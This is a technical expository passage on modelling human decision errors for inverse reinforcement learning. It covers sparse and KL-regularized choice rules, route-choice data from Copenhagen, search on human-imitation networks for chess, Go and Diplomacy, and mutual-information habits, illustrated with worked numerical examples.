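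A third option is to keep the zeros and change how the observer scores a forecast. Lee, Choi and Oh (2018) did this in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, which brought the quadratic penalty into imitation learning, the wider field of training programs to copy demonstrations. They noted that expert drivers in the same situation sometimes make different choices, such as overtaking or staying in lane. They wanted a policy that keeps several good actions and drops the rest, whereas softmax leaves noticeable probability on actions no expert would take. They prove that, among forecasts matching the average features of the demonstrations, theirs has the smallest worst-case Brier score, which is half the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Ziebart and colleagues' guarantee for Shannon entropy has the same form but uses the logarithm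 of the probability.

The choice of score explains the zero probabilities. Under a logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event no probability risks an infinite loss, so she always hedges by giving it some. Under the Brier score, the worst possible loss is 1, and hedging against very unlikely events adds more loss than it prevents. On this interpretation, a forecaster can reasonably assign an event zero probability without believing that it is impossible.

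Lee and colleagues ran both tests of their algorithm in simulation. In one, it learned several distinct ways of doing a task without losing performance. In the other, it earned higher average returns than existing imitation methods on four control problems. These results show how well a program can copy behaviour but provide no evidence on whether people's mistakes follow the sparsemax rule.

The Brier score is poorly suited to inferring rewards because, once C has dropped out of the support, a demonstrator who takes it adds 0.81 to the score whether C is worth 0 or −1,000. The Fenchel-Young loss avoids this problem. It is the highest achievable value of expected reward minus penalty, less the value from taking the observed action with certainty. In the example it is 0.06 for A, 0.56 for B and 2.06 for C, and if C were worth −1,000 it would be about 1,002. The loss is always finite, but it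 still gives the observer reason to doubt a reward function under which the demonstrator did something terrible. With Shannon entropy it reduces to the ordinary negative log-likelihood. Fosgerau and Sørensen (2026), in *Convex Duality in Perturbed Utility Route Choice*, credit Blondel and colleagues (2020) with introducing the loss in machine learning.

### What an unused action reveals

Suppose instead that the demonstrator takes A 75 percent of the time, B 25 percent and C never, over so many choices that these frequencies are exact. At temperature 1, B must be worth 0.5 less than A. C must be worth at least 0.75 less than A, because it lies at or below the threshold, but the data set no lower limit on its value, so C may be slightly worse than B or catastrophic.

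*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) calls a regularizer steep if its slope becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero. Shannon entropy is steep, but the quadratic penalty is not. A steep regularizer gives every action a positive probability, so full knowledge of the policy determines the reward, up to changes that leave the difference in total reward between any two policies the same.

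Steep regularizers have a smaller advantage in practice, because observers see a finite number of choices. To measure the value of an action that softmax predicts once in 22,000 choices, an observer needs many times that number of choices. An observer who sees a hundred choices, none of them C, can't put a lower limit on C's value under either rule. With enough additional data, the observer could estimate C's value under softmax but not under sparsemax.

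This matters if, for example, roads A and B close. A navigation service then has to choose among roads the driver has never used, and under sparsemax her record gives no information about which of them she would prefer. The upper bound can also be wrong. A driver may never take an excellent road because she hasn't heard of it, and an observer who assumes sparsemax would conclude that she dislikes it.

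### Copenhagen: a penalty on roads

People also leave some actions unused in laboratory experiments, but there is much more data from traffic. In *A perturbed utility route choice model*, Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen (2021) built a sparse model of route choice and fitted it to GPS traces of drivers around Copenhagen. They objected to models that give every possible route some traffic, since most routes through a large network make no sense.

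Their model describes a trip by the probability that it uses each road. Call this probability x for a given road, ℓ the road's length and u its utility per kilometre, which is always negative because driving costs time. The traveller solves

$$\max_x\ \sum_{\text{roads}} \ell\,\bigl[u\,x-F(x)\bigr],$$

subject to the rule that whatever enters a junction must leave it, except at the start and the end of the trip. F is a convex penalty with F(0) = 0 and a slope of zero at x = 0. The main version is F(x) = (1 + x) ln(1 + x) − x, which the paper calls a modified entropy, and the alternative is F(x) = x².

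This resembles a Tsallis penalty but applies to different probabilities. A Tsallis penalty on actions applies to the turns at one junction, or to complete routes on a list, and those probabilities add up to one. The Copenhagen model applies the penalty to each road's probability over the whole trip, and the probabilities along a route of twenty roads can add up to twenty. Two routes that share a motorway share the penalty on it, so the model treats them as near-duplicates without anyone having to group them. Because the penalty is weighted by length, the predictions also stay the same if a mapmaker splits a road in two by adding a junction.

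A road can have zero traffic because the penalty's slope at zero is finite. The first small amount of traffic on a road adds no benefit from variety, only the disutility of driving there. Fosgerau and Sørensen point out that ordinary entropy, x ln x, would force some traffic onto every road. Adding 1 inside the logarithm prevents this.

The simplest case is two separate roads of equal length between the same two places. With the quadratic penalty, the model is then the sparsemax rule at temperature 2, applied to utility per kilometre. With the modified entropy, the worse road gets no traffic once the difference in utility per kilometre reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. In the version of the model that uses only travel time, each extra minute per kilometre lowers utility per kilometre by 0.746. The slower road therefore gets no traffic when it takes about 0.93 minutes more per kilometre, or roughly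 nine minutes more on a ten-kilometre trip.

For larger networks, Yao, Fosgerau and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbed utility stochastic traffic assignment*, derive a rule for which roads get traffic. Each junction has a number that measures the remaining cost of reaching the destination, including the penalty on a little extra traffic. A road gets traffic only if driving it lowers this number by more than the road itself costs. Loops and roads that lead away from the destination can never meet this condition.

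Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen compare their model with logit, the economists' name for softmax choice, only on a toy network with six links and four sensible routes. Three routes have the same cost, and the fourth costs twice as much. Two of the three cheaper routes share their first half. The sparse model gives 42 percent of the traffic to the separate route, 29 percent to each of the overlapping routes and none to the expensive one. Logit gives the three cheaper routes 33 percent each and the expensive one 0.6 percent. When the cost of one overlapping route rises slightly, the sparse model moves traffic mainly to the route that overlaps with it, while logit increases traffic on the other three by the same proportion.

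The paper describes this comparison as clearly favouring its model, but the comparison uses no data from drivers. It fits the logit parameters to the sparse model's predictions, so it shows how the models differ but not which is more accurate. Much of the difference comes from how they handle overlapping routes. A logit model corrected for overlap gave 40, 29 and 29 percent, close to the sparse model, but still sent 0.7 percent along the expensive route.

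### What 1.3 million trips showed

The raw data covered about 9.5 million trips between June and August 2019. Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen kept only the trips they could match completely to the road map, and trimmed the starts and ends so that many trips shared the same endpoints. After further exclusions, 1,337,096 trips remained between 8,046 pairs of origins and destinations, about 166 per pair. The network had 30,773 links.

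They then estimated how much drivers dislike travel time on different types of road. In the most detailed version, the adjusted R-squared, a measure of the share of variation the model explains, was 0.409 with the modified entropy and 0.404 with the quadratic penalty. With travel time as the only explanatory variable, the values were 0.3629 and 0.3625. The two penalties have different curvature but fit nearly equally well, and both allow a road to have zero probability. These figures cannot test whether any road's probability is really zero, because the regression uses only roads that at least one driver took.

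A better test is whether the model predicts which road links nobody uses. It predicted 12,133 unused links and the data contained 12,063, with an overlap of 79 percent. About 39 percent of all links went unused, so random guesses would have been right about 39 percent of the time. This is a success for a model with nine parameters, although some of the predictions were probably easy. All the trips ran between 100 starting points and 100 end points, and many links are far from any sensible route between them.

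If no driver uses a road, the probability of choosing it could be zero or just very small. A softmax model that gave the road a one-in-a-billion chance per trip would also predict no traffic in 1.3 million trips. To show that exact zeros are better, someone would have to find that softmax predicts noticeable traffic on roads that drivers avoid.

The reverse test, whether drivers ever do what the model rules out, is more demanding. About 85 percent of trips stayed entirely on roads that the model predicted for their origin and destination. The other 15 percent, about 200,000 trips, used at least one road to which the model assigned no traffic. Taken literally, the model with its estimated parameters is refuted by any one of these trips.

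The true share is probably higher. Before this test, the authors discarded 155,781 trips as nonsensical because the drivers may have made detours for errands. These were trips with more than 5 percent of their travel cost outside the roads permitted by a lenient version of the same model, which had a weaker penalty on travel time and so permitted more roads. If those trips would also have failed the final test, as seems likely, the share that strays rises from 15 to about 24 percent. The exclusion makes sense for planning roads, but it removes the most interesting cases for studying human error, because a driver who got badly lost looks the same as one who stopped to collect a child from school.

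Most of the remaining departures were small, and almost every trip had less than a fifth of its travel cost outside the predicted set. Some departures may arise because the model uses average speeds over three months, so a driver who avoids a traffic jam can seem to stray. The model also assumes that everyone has the same preferences, but some people may like a particular road. Drivers' mistakes could also account for a large part of the departures, even if they are rare at any one junction. If each trip passes forty junctions and drivers take a wrong turning at one in 250, about 15 percent of trips will contain a mistake.

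An observer inferring rewards should include traffic jams and personal tastes in the reward function, which would bring the trips back into the support. Wrong turns belong in a separate lapse term, because no plausible change to the reward would explain them. The Copenhagen estimates don't separate these causes. They come from average traffic on each road, so a road that one driver in 166 took counts as part of the support, even if the fitted model later gives it zero.

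### Later versions of the model

Averaging also loses information about individual drivers. Fosgerau, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data*, developed a method that works with single trips, and this exposed the zero-likelihood problem. They simulated drivers who followed the sparse model exactly, then tried to recover their preferences by maximum likelihood, the standard method for softmax. Maximum likelihood failed to return an answer in 25 percent of runs with 200 trips, 70 percent with 1,000 trips, and every run with 10,000 or more.

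These failures occurred even though the model was correct. Every simulated trip was possible under the true preferences, but while searching for them, the computer tried other preferences under which some trip in the data was impossible. This becomes more likely as the number of trips grows, so extra data makes the method more likely to fail.

They solve this by measuring the squared differences between each observed route and the predicted probabilities of using each road, which stay finite when a prediction is zero. Minimising these differences directly recovered the true preferences accurately, and a faster approximation did nearly as well. However, the method still assumes that the average of many trips equals the prediction, so a prediction of zero for a road means that nobody ever drives there. If a driver does, the squared differences can still be calculated, but the model can't explain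 her choice.

Fosgerau, Nielsen and colleagues applied the method with a quadratic penalty to 18,019 trips by 574 people, recorded in Denmark in 2024 and 2025. The inferred preferences look reasonable. Combined with a driving cost of 2.83 kroner per kilometre, they imply that drivers value an hour at about 220 kroner. The standard errors grow by a factor of 3.5 to 5.1 when the calculation allows for correlation between trips by the same person. Each driver's departures from the prediction therefore tend to repeat from trip to trip, which fits stable tastes or routines much better than independent random error on each trip.

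Yao and Zhang bring the approach closer to ordinary IRL. They put a true Tsallis penalty, with an order between 1 and 2, on the choice of road at each junction, and let drivers plan ahead using a version of the soft Bellman equation. On a small example network, every road gets some traffic at order 1, but roads that lead back towards the start get none at order 1.5. Orders strictly between 1 and 2 also have a practical advantage over sparsemax, because the probabilities change smoothly as an action's probability falls to zero, whereas under sparsemax their rate of change jumps.

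A driver who plans ahead collects the bonus for options at every junction, and may gain more from these bonuses than she loses by driving around. Yao and Zhang guarantee a finite solution if the highest achievable reward minus penalty for a single step is negative at every junction. Take a junction with three exits that each have a reward of −1, at temperature 1. Under Shannon entropy the bonus is 1.10, so the total is positive and the guarantee does not apply. Under the quadratic penalty the bonus is only 0.33, so the total is negative and the guarantee applies. In one of their examples, which uses Shannon entropy and roads that form a loop with zero reward, the computed value of being on the road grows without bound.

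These successors compare estimation methods on simulated trips and test their algorithms on benchmark networks, and Yao and Zhang leave the estimation of preferences from observed choices to future work. The most informative comparison for studying human error is still missing. It would fit softmax and a sparse model to the same real trips, including the nonsensical ones, and score both with a measure that stays finite when a model gives an observed trip zero probability.

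## KL penalties: mistakes as a pull towards a fixed default

Shannon entropy and the quadratic penalty cannot describe a demonstrator who, out of habit, takes a worse action more often than a better one. A modeller can represent a habit by moving the penalty's lowest point away from the centre of the triangle of policies. The new lowest point is the default policy π₀, which the demonstrator would follow if reward had no influence.

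The most common penalty of this kind is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy lies from the default:

$$\Omega(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Its slope in the probability of an action is ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1, so at the summit any two actions satisfy

$$Q(A)-Q(B)=\tau\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)}-\ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right].$$

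The odds between A and B are therefore the default odds multiplied by the exponential of the difference in value over temperature. Since the probabilities add up to one, the full rule is

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\tau}}.$$

If the default is uniform, the same factor appears in every term and cancels, which leaves softmax.

Suppose the demonstrator's default is to take A 10 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 70 percent. At temperature 1, multiplying the softmax weights of 7.39, 4.48 and 1 by these default probabilities gives 0.74, 0.90 and 0.70, which normalize to choice probabilities of 0.32, 0.38 and 0.30. Her most frequent choice is now B, although A is better. Compared with the default, reward still triples A's share and cuts C's by more than half.

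| Temperature | Softmax: A, B, C | KL penalty with default 10, 20, 70: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72%, 27%, 1% | 54%, 39%, 7% |
| 1 | 57%, 35%, 8% | 32%, 38%, 30% |
| 2 | 47%, 36%, 17% | 19%, 30%, 50% |
| 10 | 36%, 34%, 30% | 12%, 22%, 66% |

With this default, A is the most frequent choice only at temperatures below 0.72, and C, the worst action, is the most frequent above 1.20. At a high temperature, a KL demonstrator follows her habit instead of choosing at random as a softmax demonstrator would, so her mistakes lean towards the actions she usually takes. For example, a tired driver on a Saturday errand is much more likely to turn towards her office than into a street she has never used, even if both turns would delay her by five minutes.

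### Deliberation that starts from the default

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) treats the default as what an agent would choose before thinking, and the penalty as the effort of thinking. It models thinking as a search, like looking for a long straw in an enormous pile by pulling out straws at random. If a fraction p of the draws would succeed, the search takes 1/p draws on average. The paper assumes that the effort depends continuously on p, falls as p rises, and adds up over stages, so that narrowing the pile to a half and then to a fifth of that half takes as much effort as narrowing it to a tenth directly. Only a multiple of −ln p meets these conditions. With the temperature as the multiplier, the agent's objective is expected reward minus temperature times KL divergence.

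They also give a procedure that produces these choices. The agent draws one option from the default and accepts it with probability e^((Q − Q\*)/τ), where Q\* is the value of the best option. Otherwise she draws again. In the example at temperature 1, she always accepts A when she draws it, and accepts B 61 percent of the time and C 14 percent. She makes about 3.2 draws on average and chooses A, B and C in the proportions 32, 38 and 30. At temperature 0.25 she rejects B and C more often, so she makes about 7.9 draws on average and chooses A 79 percent of the time.

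In this procedure, she does not have to calculate how much effort thinking takes. Ortega and colleagues consider this essential, because an agent who weighed that effort would face a harder problem than the original one, and solving it would take effort that she would also have to weigh, and so on without end. They suppose that she pursues reward alone and runs out of resources at a moment she cannot foresee. To an outside observer, the interrupted choice looks like a deliberate compromise between reward and effort. On this reading, her departures from the best action are errors in the ordinary sense.

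The procedure requires her to know how good the best option is before she has found it. Setting the bar too high only lengthens the search, but setting it too low changes how often she chooses each option. If she sets it at 1.5, she accepts A and B whenever either comes to mind, and the shares become 22, 44 and 34 percent, which the KL rule cannot produce at any temperature. People who settle for "good enough" may well behave like this. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Adaptive Neural Network Priors* (Hihn, Gottwald and Braun, 2018) describes a different process, which starts from one option drawn from the default and keeps trying small changes to it until time runs out. In tests on artificial tasks, more steps brought higher rewards. When this process is interrupted, its choices follow the KL rule only approximately.

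A default also removes two of the odder predictions of Shannon entropy. In the bus problem, the modeller can give the car a default probability of a half and each bus a quarter, and the commuter then drives half the time. (The modeller still has to decide that the buses are two versions of one option.) The bonus for having options disappears too. The value of a state becomes

$$V(s)=\tau\ln\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau},$$

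which never exceeds the value of the best action and falls to the default's average reward as the temperature rises. With a uniform default at every junction, ten worthless endings are worth 0, the same as one. At the fork, the demonstrator takes the worthless branch 12 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent under Shannon entropy. She would also be glad to lose C, since removing it raises the value of her menu from 1.46 to 1.78. So a uniform default reproduces softmax within one state, but the two penalties can lead to different plans when menus differ in size.

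### Habit mistaken for desire

The KL penalty can be split into two parts. Subtracting it from expected reward is the same as adding the entropy bonus and adding τ ln π₀(a) to the reward for each action. A demonstrator with reward r and default π₀ therefore behaves exactly like an entropy-regularized demonstrator whose reward is

$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\tau\ln\pi_0(a\mid s).$$

This is the reward that an observer who assumes Shannon entropy will infer, up to the usual ambiguities. When the demonstrator chooses A, B and C in the proportions 32, 38 and 30, the observer concludes that B is worth 0.19 more than A and that A is worth only 0.05 more than C. In fact, B is worth 0.5 less than A, and A is worth 2 more than C. An assistant acting on the observer's estimates would choose B for her, and if B were unavailable it would have little reason to prefer A to C. The error can be large. At temperature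 1, an action with a default probability of one in a thousand appears 6.9 worse than it is.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the two descriptions predict the same behaviour. Watching her in new surroundings may not help either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, under entropy regularization, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. But if she has a habit that stays the same throughout, the method recovers the sum of reward and habit, because this sum acts as her reward in each setting.

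Some assumption has to come from outside the data. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) treats the default, the temperature and the reward as parameters of one planner, and lets the analyst fix some and infer the rest. An analyst studying doctors could fix the reward at what a clinical guideline recommends and infer their habits. To learn what the doctors value, the analyst would have to fix the default instead. Both analyses can use the same record of the doctors' choices, and the accuracy of each depends on the accuracy of what the analyst fixed.

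Experiments can supply the missing information. The simplest approach is to observe the person when nothing depends on her choice, since she should then follow her default. An experimenter who controls the rewards can also change their size. Under the KL rule, the log-odds between two actions are the sum of a habit term and a value term, and only the value term changes with the size of the rewards. Doubling the rewards in the example changes the shares to 54, 39 and 7 percent. The log-odds of A over B rise by 0.5, which is the true difference in value at temperature 1. Subtracting this rise from the original log-odds gives the habit term.

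Time pressure gives a weaker test that requires no control over the rewards. If hurrying raises the temperature, it moves choices towards the default, so an action that becomes less common relative to another under time pressure is the more valuable of the two. In the example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes B even more common relative to A, which indicates that A is the better action. These tests fail if the default changes with the stakes or the time pressure, or if higher stakes also lower the temperature.

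*Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (Ortega, 2026) uses changes in the stakes to measure the penalty. The experimenter multiplies the losses by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 and records the choices at each level. In the example, the average reward, measured at full stakes, is 0.85 over the whole range and 1.21 when the factor is 1. The difference of 0.36 is the demonstrator's penalty, and this calculation doesn't assume that the penalty is KL. Ortega applied the method to simulated decision-makers and to machine-learning programs. With people, an experimenter can scale the rewards she controls, such as money, but not pride or boredom.

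### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

In board games the reward is known, since players want to win, so researchers can instead ask what strength of pull towards a default best predicts players' moves. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, took their defaults from neural networks that imitate human players. For chess they used three existing networks called Maia, each trained on about 10 million online games between players of similar strength. For Go they trained a network on roughly 73,000 professional games. They then ran a short search of 50 simulated continuations per move, with a penalty for departing from the network's probabilities.

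The table gives the percentage of human moves that the model's top choice matched. The numbers in the headings are the weight on the default, which decreases from left to right, so the pull weakens. Chess ratings are on the Elo scale, where higher numbers mean stronger players.

| Players predicted | Default alone | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
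| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

A moderate pull predicts best in every row. The gains are small, between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points, but larger than the standard error of about 0.1. The search improves predictions more for stronger chess players, and a weaker pull predicts their moves best, as one would expect if they calculate more. The search had a much greater effect on playing strength than on prediction. Jacob and colleagues played 1,000 games between the searching program and the network alone at each setting. At some settings, the program won more than 90 percent of the games while still predicting human moves better than the network did.

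However, these results do not test the exponential rule, because the chess and Go search approximately solves a problem in which the KL divergence runs in the opposite direction, from the default to the policy. The solution to that problem is π(a) = τπ₀(a)/(μ − Q(a)), where the constant μ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the logarithmic penalty from the first section, weighted by the default, and it leaves bad moves much more likely than an exponential would. Jacob and colleagues say that the exact form of the penalty has not mattered much in their applications.

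They did use the standard direction for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which everyone moves at once, played here without messages between players. On each turn, their program considered up to 30 likely actions per player and looked for an equilibrium in which each player balances reward against departures from the human default. With a uniform default, this becomes the quantal response equilibrium, an established economic model in which all players make softmax errors and account for one another's errors.

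They tested how well each version predicted moves in 226 human games, and measured its strength in 700 games against six copies of the imitation network. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as the network and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weight of 0.001, it scored about 5 percent more than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6 percent better. No setting clearly predicted people better than imitation alone. The evidence that adding value to a default improves prediction therefore comes from the games that used the other formula. Diplomacy differs from chess in too many ways to conclude that the exponential explains the difference in results.

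Later work on chess found the same pattern with better networks. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a program called Allie on 91 million games and let it search for longer in positions where it predicted a person would think for longer. Search raised the share of human moves it predicted correctly only from 55.7 to 55.9 percent, and the improvement came at ratings of 2300 and above. Search had a much larger effect on how closely Allie matched its opponents' strength. In 7,483 games with 2,412 people, the average gap in rating was 127 points without search, 80 with a fixed amount and 49 with the adaptive amount. Against players rated about 2500, the network alone performed at a level of 2136 and the adaptive version at 2528.

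The adaptive search resembles a temperature that falls when a person stops to think. The fixed and adaptive versions both matched 55.9 percent of moves, so move prediction doesn't support this refinement.

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, kept a newer human-imitation network fixed and added a correction to the log-probabilities of its 16 most probable moves. The sum has the form of the KL rule, except that the correction need not be proportional to value. A small network learns it from a chess engine's evaluations and other information. The correction lowered the negative log-likelihood by under 1 percent for ratings between 2500 and 2800, 4.3 percent between 2800 and 2900, and 21.9 percent above 3000.

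For players below 2800, Carlson supplied engine evaluations only in the slower "rapid" games, which made up a small part of the data. Most predictions for these players therefore had no information about value, so they are weak evidence that only elite players depart from the default by calculating. Comparisons between models with and without evaluations are more reliable. In chess, the evaluations improved the fit by 2.3 percent at 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6 percent above 3000. In Go, they added nothing for strong amateurs and about 2 percent for professionals, both before and after superhuman Go programs appeared.

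### What a default learned from human games leaves out

In the KL model, the default is what a person would do if reward had no influence. An imitation network instead learns choices already influenced by reward, because the players in its training data were trying to win. Suppose the demonstrator in the running example follows the KL rule at temperature 1, and a network learns her choice probabilities perfectly as 32, 38 and 30 percent. Using these as the default and adding the rewards again at temperature 1 gives 54, 39 and 7 percent, which is how she would choose at temperature 0.5. This counts the reward twice, so the model predicts her choices less well.

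Search could therefore not improve the predictions of a perfect imitation network. The gains in chess and Go measure what the networks failed to learn, which is probably calculation many moves deep. These gains are consistent with the idea that people start from intuition and correct it by thinking, but we can learn little from them about how much human error comes from habit. The small gain at a rating of 1100 could mean that weaker players rarely calculate, or that the network had already learned the results of their calculations.

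The double counting is worse in inverse reinforcement learning. If the observer uses the demonstrator's own choice frequencies in a state as her default there, the default already explains those frequencies, so the observer infers equal rewards for A, B and C and attributes all her preferences to habit. A default estimated from a large population only partly avoids this, since it still reflects the preferences most people share.

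Population averages can also hide individual mistakes. Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest Maia networks, when they mostly play their top choice, seem to beat the players they imitate, because different players make different errors and these average out. Carlson gave the model a short numerical description of each player's style, but this improved the fit by only 0.4 percent for players rated above 2500 and 1.1 percent for club players, with the largest gain among the weakest. Either personal habits account for little of what the shared default misses, or the description was too crude to capture them.

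### Actions outside the default

The KL penalty is infinite if the demonstrator takes an action whose default probability is zero. No reward is large enough to make her take it, so observing it even once rules out the model. Sparsemax also excludes very bad actions, but a KL penalty can exclude excellent ones too. The usual fix is to give every action some small default probability, but the probability chosen affects the inferred reward. If an observer lowers it from one in a thousand to one in a million, they must infer that the demonstrator values the action 6.9τ more to explain the same behaviour.

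Ortega compares KL with two other divergences. Both, like KL, depend on the ratio of each action's probability to its default probability. The Pearson chi-squared divergence averages (ratio − 1)² under the default, and the squared Hellinger divergence averages (√ratio − 1)². A comparison at equal temperatures would be misleading, but one can set the temperatures so that small departures from the default cost the same under all three. With the default held fixed at 10, 20 and 70 percent, the running example then gives these shares:

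| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson chi-squared | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| KL | 32% | 38% | 30% |
| Squared Hellinger | 36% | 33% | 30% |

The chi-squared penalty keeps the demonstrator closest to her default because it grows quickly as an action's probability rises above its default value. Its slope is finite at zero probability, so at low enough temperatures she stops taking bad actions completely, as with sparsemax. The Hellinger penalty grows slowly enough that A is her most frequent choice. The Hellinger divergence equals the sum of (√π(a) − √π₀(a))², which stays finite when the default probability is zero, so a large enough reward can make her take an action she never takes by default. Ortega's analysis uses the decision-maker's average behaviour across situations as the default, whereas the examples here keep the default fixed.

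### Actions near the default

All three divergences compare probabilities action by action, without accounting for how similar the actions are. Suppose a person can give 0 to 40 tokens to a shared fund and always gives 10. Always giving 11 and always giving 40 both have an infinite KL divergence from this habit. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (Evans, Ardon and Ganesh, 2025) proposes a penalty based on the Wasserstein distance instead. This distance is the least work needed to turn the default into the policy by moving probability between actions, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. The distance from her habit is 1 for always giving 11 tokens and 30 for always giving 40.

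They illustrate it with data from an earlier experiment on cooperation. Groups of four people played 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 40 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally, so a player got back 0.4 tokens for each token she contributed. A player who cared only about her own earnings would contribute nothing. Contributions gradually fell over the rounds, and most changes in a player's expected contribution were smaller than 5 tokens.

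Evans and colleagues calculated the distance between each player's policy and three possible defaults: a uniform policy, the player's policy in the previous round, and contributing nothing. The KL divergence was generally infinite for the last two. Replacing the zeros with small probabilities made it finite, but it still grew very large in the early rounds. The Wasserstein distance had neither problem, which shows that it is convenient to compute. They did not fit a model of choice, so the data do not show that people find actions far from a default harder to choose.

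The small changes may also be partly due to the method. Evans and colleagues did not observe policies, so they used each player's record of past contributions as her policy. The average of that record can move by at most 40/t tokens in round t, so by at most 5 from the eighth round on, however erratic the player is.

The Wasserstein penalty's predictions raise a further difficulty. The penalty is convex but not strongly convex, so the first section's guarantee of a single optimal policy does not apply. Each portion of the default's probability moves to whichever action offers the most reward after subtracting the penalty for the move. A selfish player in this game loses 0.6 for each token she contributes. If the penalty for a move is proportional to its distance, she drops to zero at once when the temperature is below 0.6 and never changes when it is above. Evans and colleagues also allow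 the penalty to rise with the square of the distance. At a temperature of 0.1, she would then cut her contribution by 3 tokens a round, which looks more like the gradual decline in the data.

Neither version adds randomness of its own, so for a person with one fixed habit, every action but one has zero probability. Under both versions, a selfish player's expected contribution also cannot rise. In the data, however, increases were about as common as decreases. The increases could be chance draws from a varied habit, or the players may have valued cooperation, which would belong in the reward function.

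A KL model can take account of nearness if the default does. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models a user who accepts or rejects an AI assistant's suggested changes to a design. The log-odds of acceptance are the gain in value divided by the temperature, minus a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The penalty comes from the default, since a user who puts no effort into judging a large change tends to reject it. Habit can again be confused with reward, because a rejection may mean that the user dislikes the proposal or that she finds it too hard to assess. Zhu and colleagues separate the two by assuming how the penalty depends on distance and choosing proposals that test it. The most informative proposals about the penalty are ones the user will probably reject. So far they have tested the approach only on simulated users.

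The same device would suit the contribution game. A default that peaks at the player's last contribution and falls off on either side would make small changes likely and keep every amount possible. It could also have peaks at multiples of five, which the players favoured. A distance measure that uses only the difference between two amounts cannot capture that preference, though Evans and colleagues point out that one designed around such prominent numbers could.

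## A default learned from one's own choices: experiments on habit

A modeller who uses a fixed default has to decide in advance what the demonstrator's habits are. The alternative is to derive them from her behaviour, by setting the default probability of each action to how often she takes it across all the situations she meets. Call this average P(a), and let P(s) be how often she meets state s. Averaged over states, the KL penalty then becomes

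$$I(S;A)=\sum_s P(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{P(a)},\qquad P(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

This is the mutual information between states and actions, also called policy complexity. It measures how much her choices depend on the situation. It is zero if she behaves the same way everywhere, and 2 bits if she meets four situations equally often and responds to each with a different action. The best policy adds the logarithm of an action's overall frequency to its value:

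$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\left[\frac{Q(s,a)}{\tau}+\ln P(a)\right].$$

*Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) applies this penalty to artificial agents. It uses the fact that a policy's average divergence from the default is smallest when the default is the policy's own average action distribution. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022), which treats IRL, also starts from the idea of penalizing information, but it fixes the default as uniform and so returns to softmax.

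With a learned default, the demonstrator makes mistakes only because different situations call for different actions. The running example has one state, so her average behaviour is the same as her behaviour in that state. The penalty is therefore zero whatever she does, so she always takes A, at any temperature.

### Calculating the habit

The policy and the default depend on each other. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm from information theory finds both by calculating the best policy for the current default, averaging that policy over states to get a new default, and repeating until neither changes.

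Suppose a demonstrator sees a picture of a cat, a dog or a bird, equally often, and presses J, K or L. J earns 1 for the cat and the dog, K earns 1 for the bird, and every other press earns 0. The temperature is 0.5. The first round starts from a uniform default and gives the softmax rule, so she presses the right key 79 percent of the time and each wrong key 11 percent. Averaging her choice probabilities over the pictures gives a new default that favours J, and later rounds strengthen this preference.

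| Default after | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Round 1 | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| Round 2 | 66% | 31% | 3% |
| Round 3 | 70% | 30% | 1% |
| Many rounds | 72% | 28% | 0% |

With the final default, she correctly presses J for 95 percent of cats and dogs and K for 74 percent of birds. She makes slightly more mistakes on birds than a softmax demonstrator and far fewer on cats and dogs. Her average reward is 0.88 per picture, compared with 0.79 under softmax, although the two policies have almost the same complexity (0.39 and 0.38 bits). A habit of pressing J is therefore a sensible use of limited attention, even though it causes most of her mistakes on birds.

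When the temperature rises to 1, the demonstrator with a learned default presses J for 69 percent of birds, up from 26 percent, but presses K for only 6 percent of cats and dogs, up from 5 percent. Under softmax, the same change raises the probability of each wrong key from 11 to 21 percent. At temperatures above 1.44, the demonstrator with a learned default presses J for every picture.

### Lai and Gershman's three tasks

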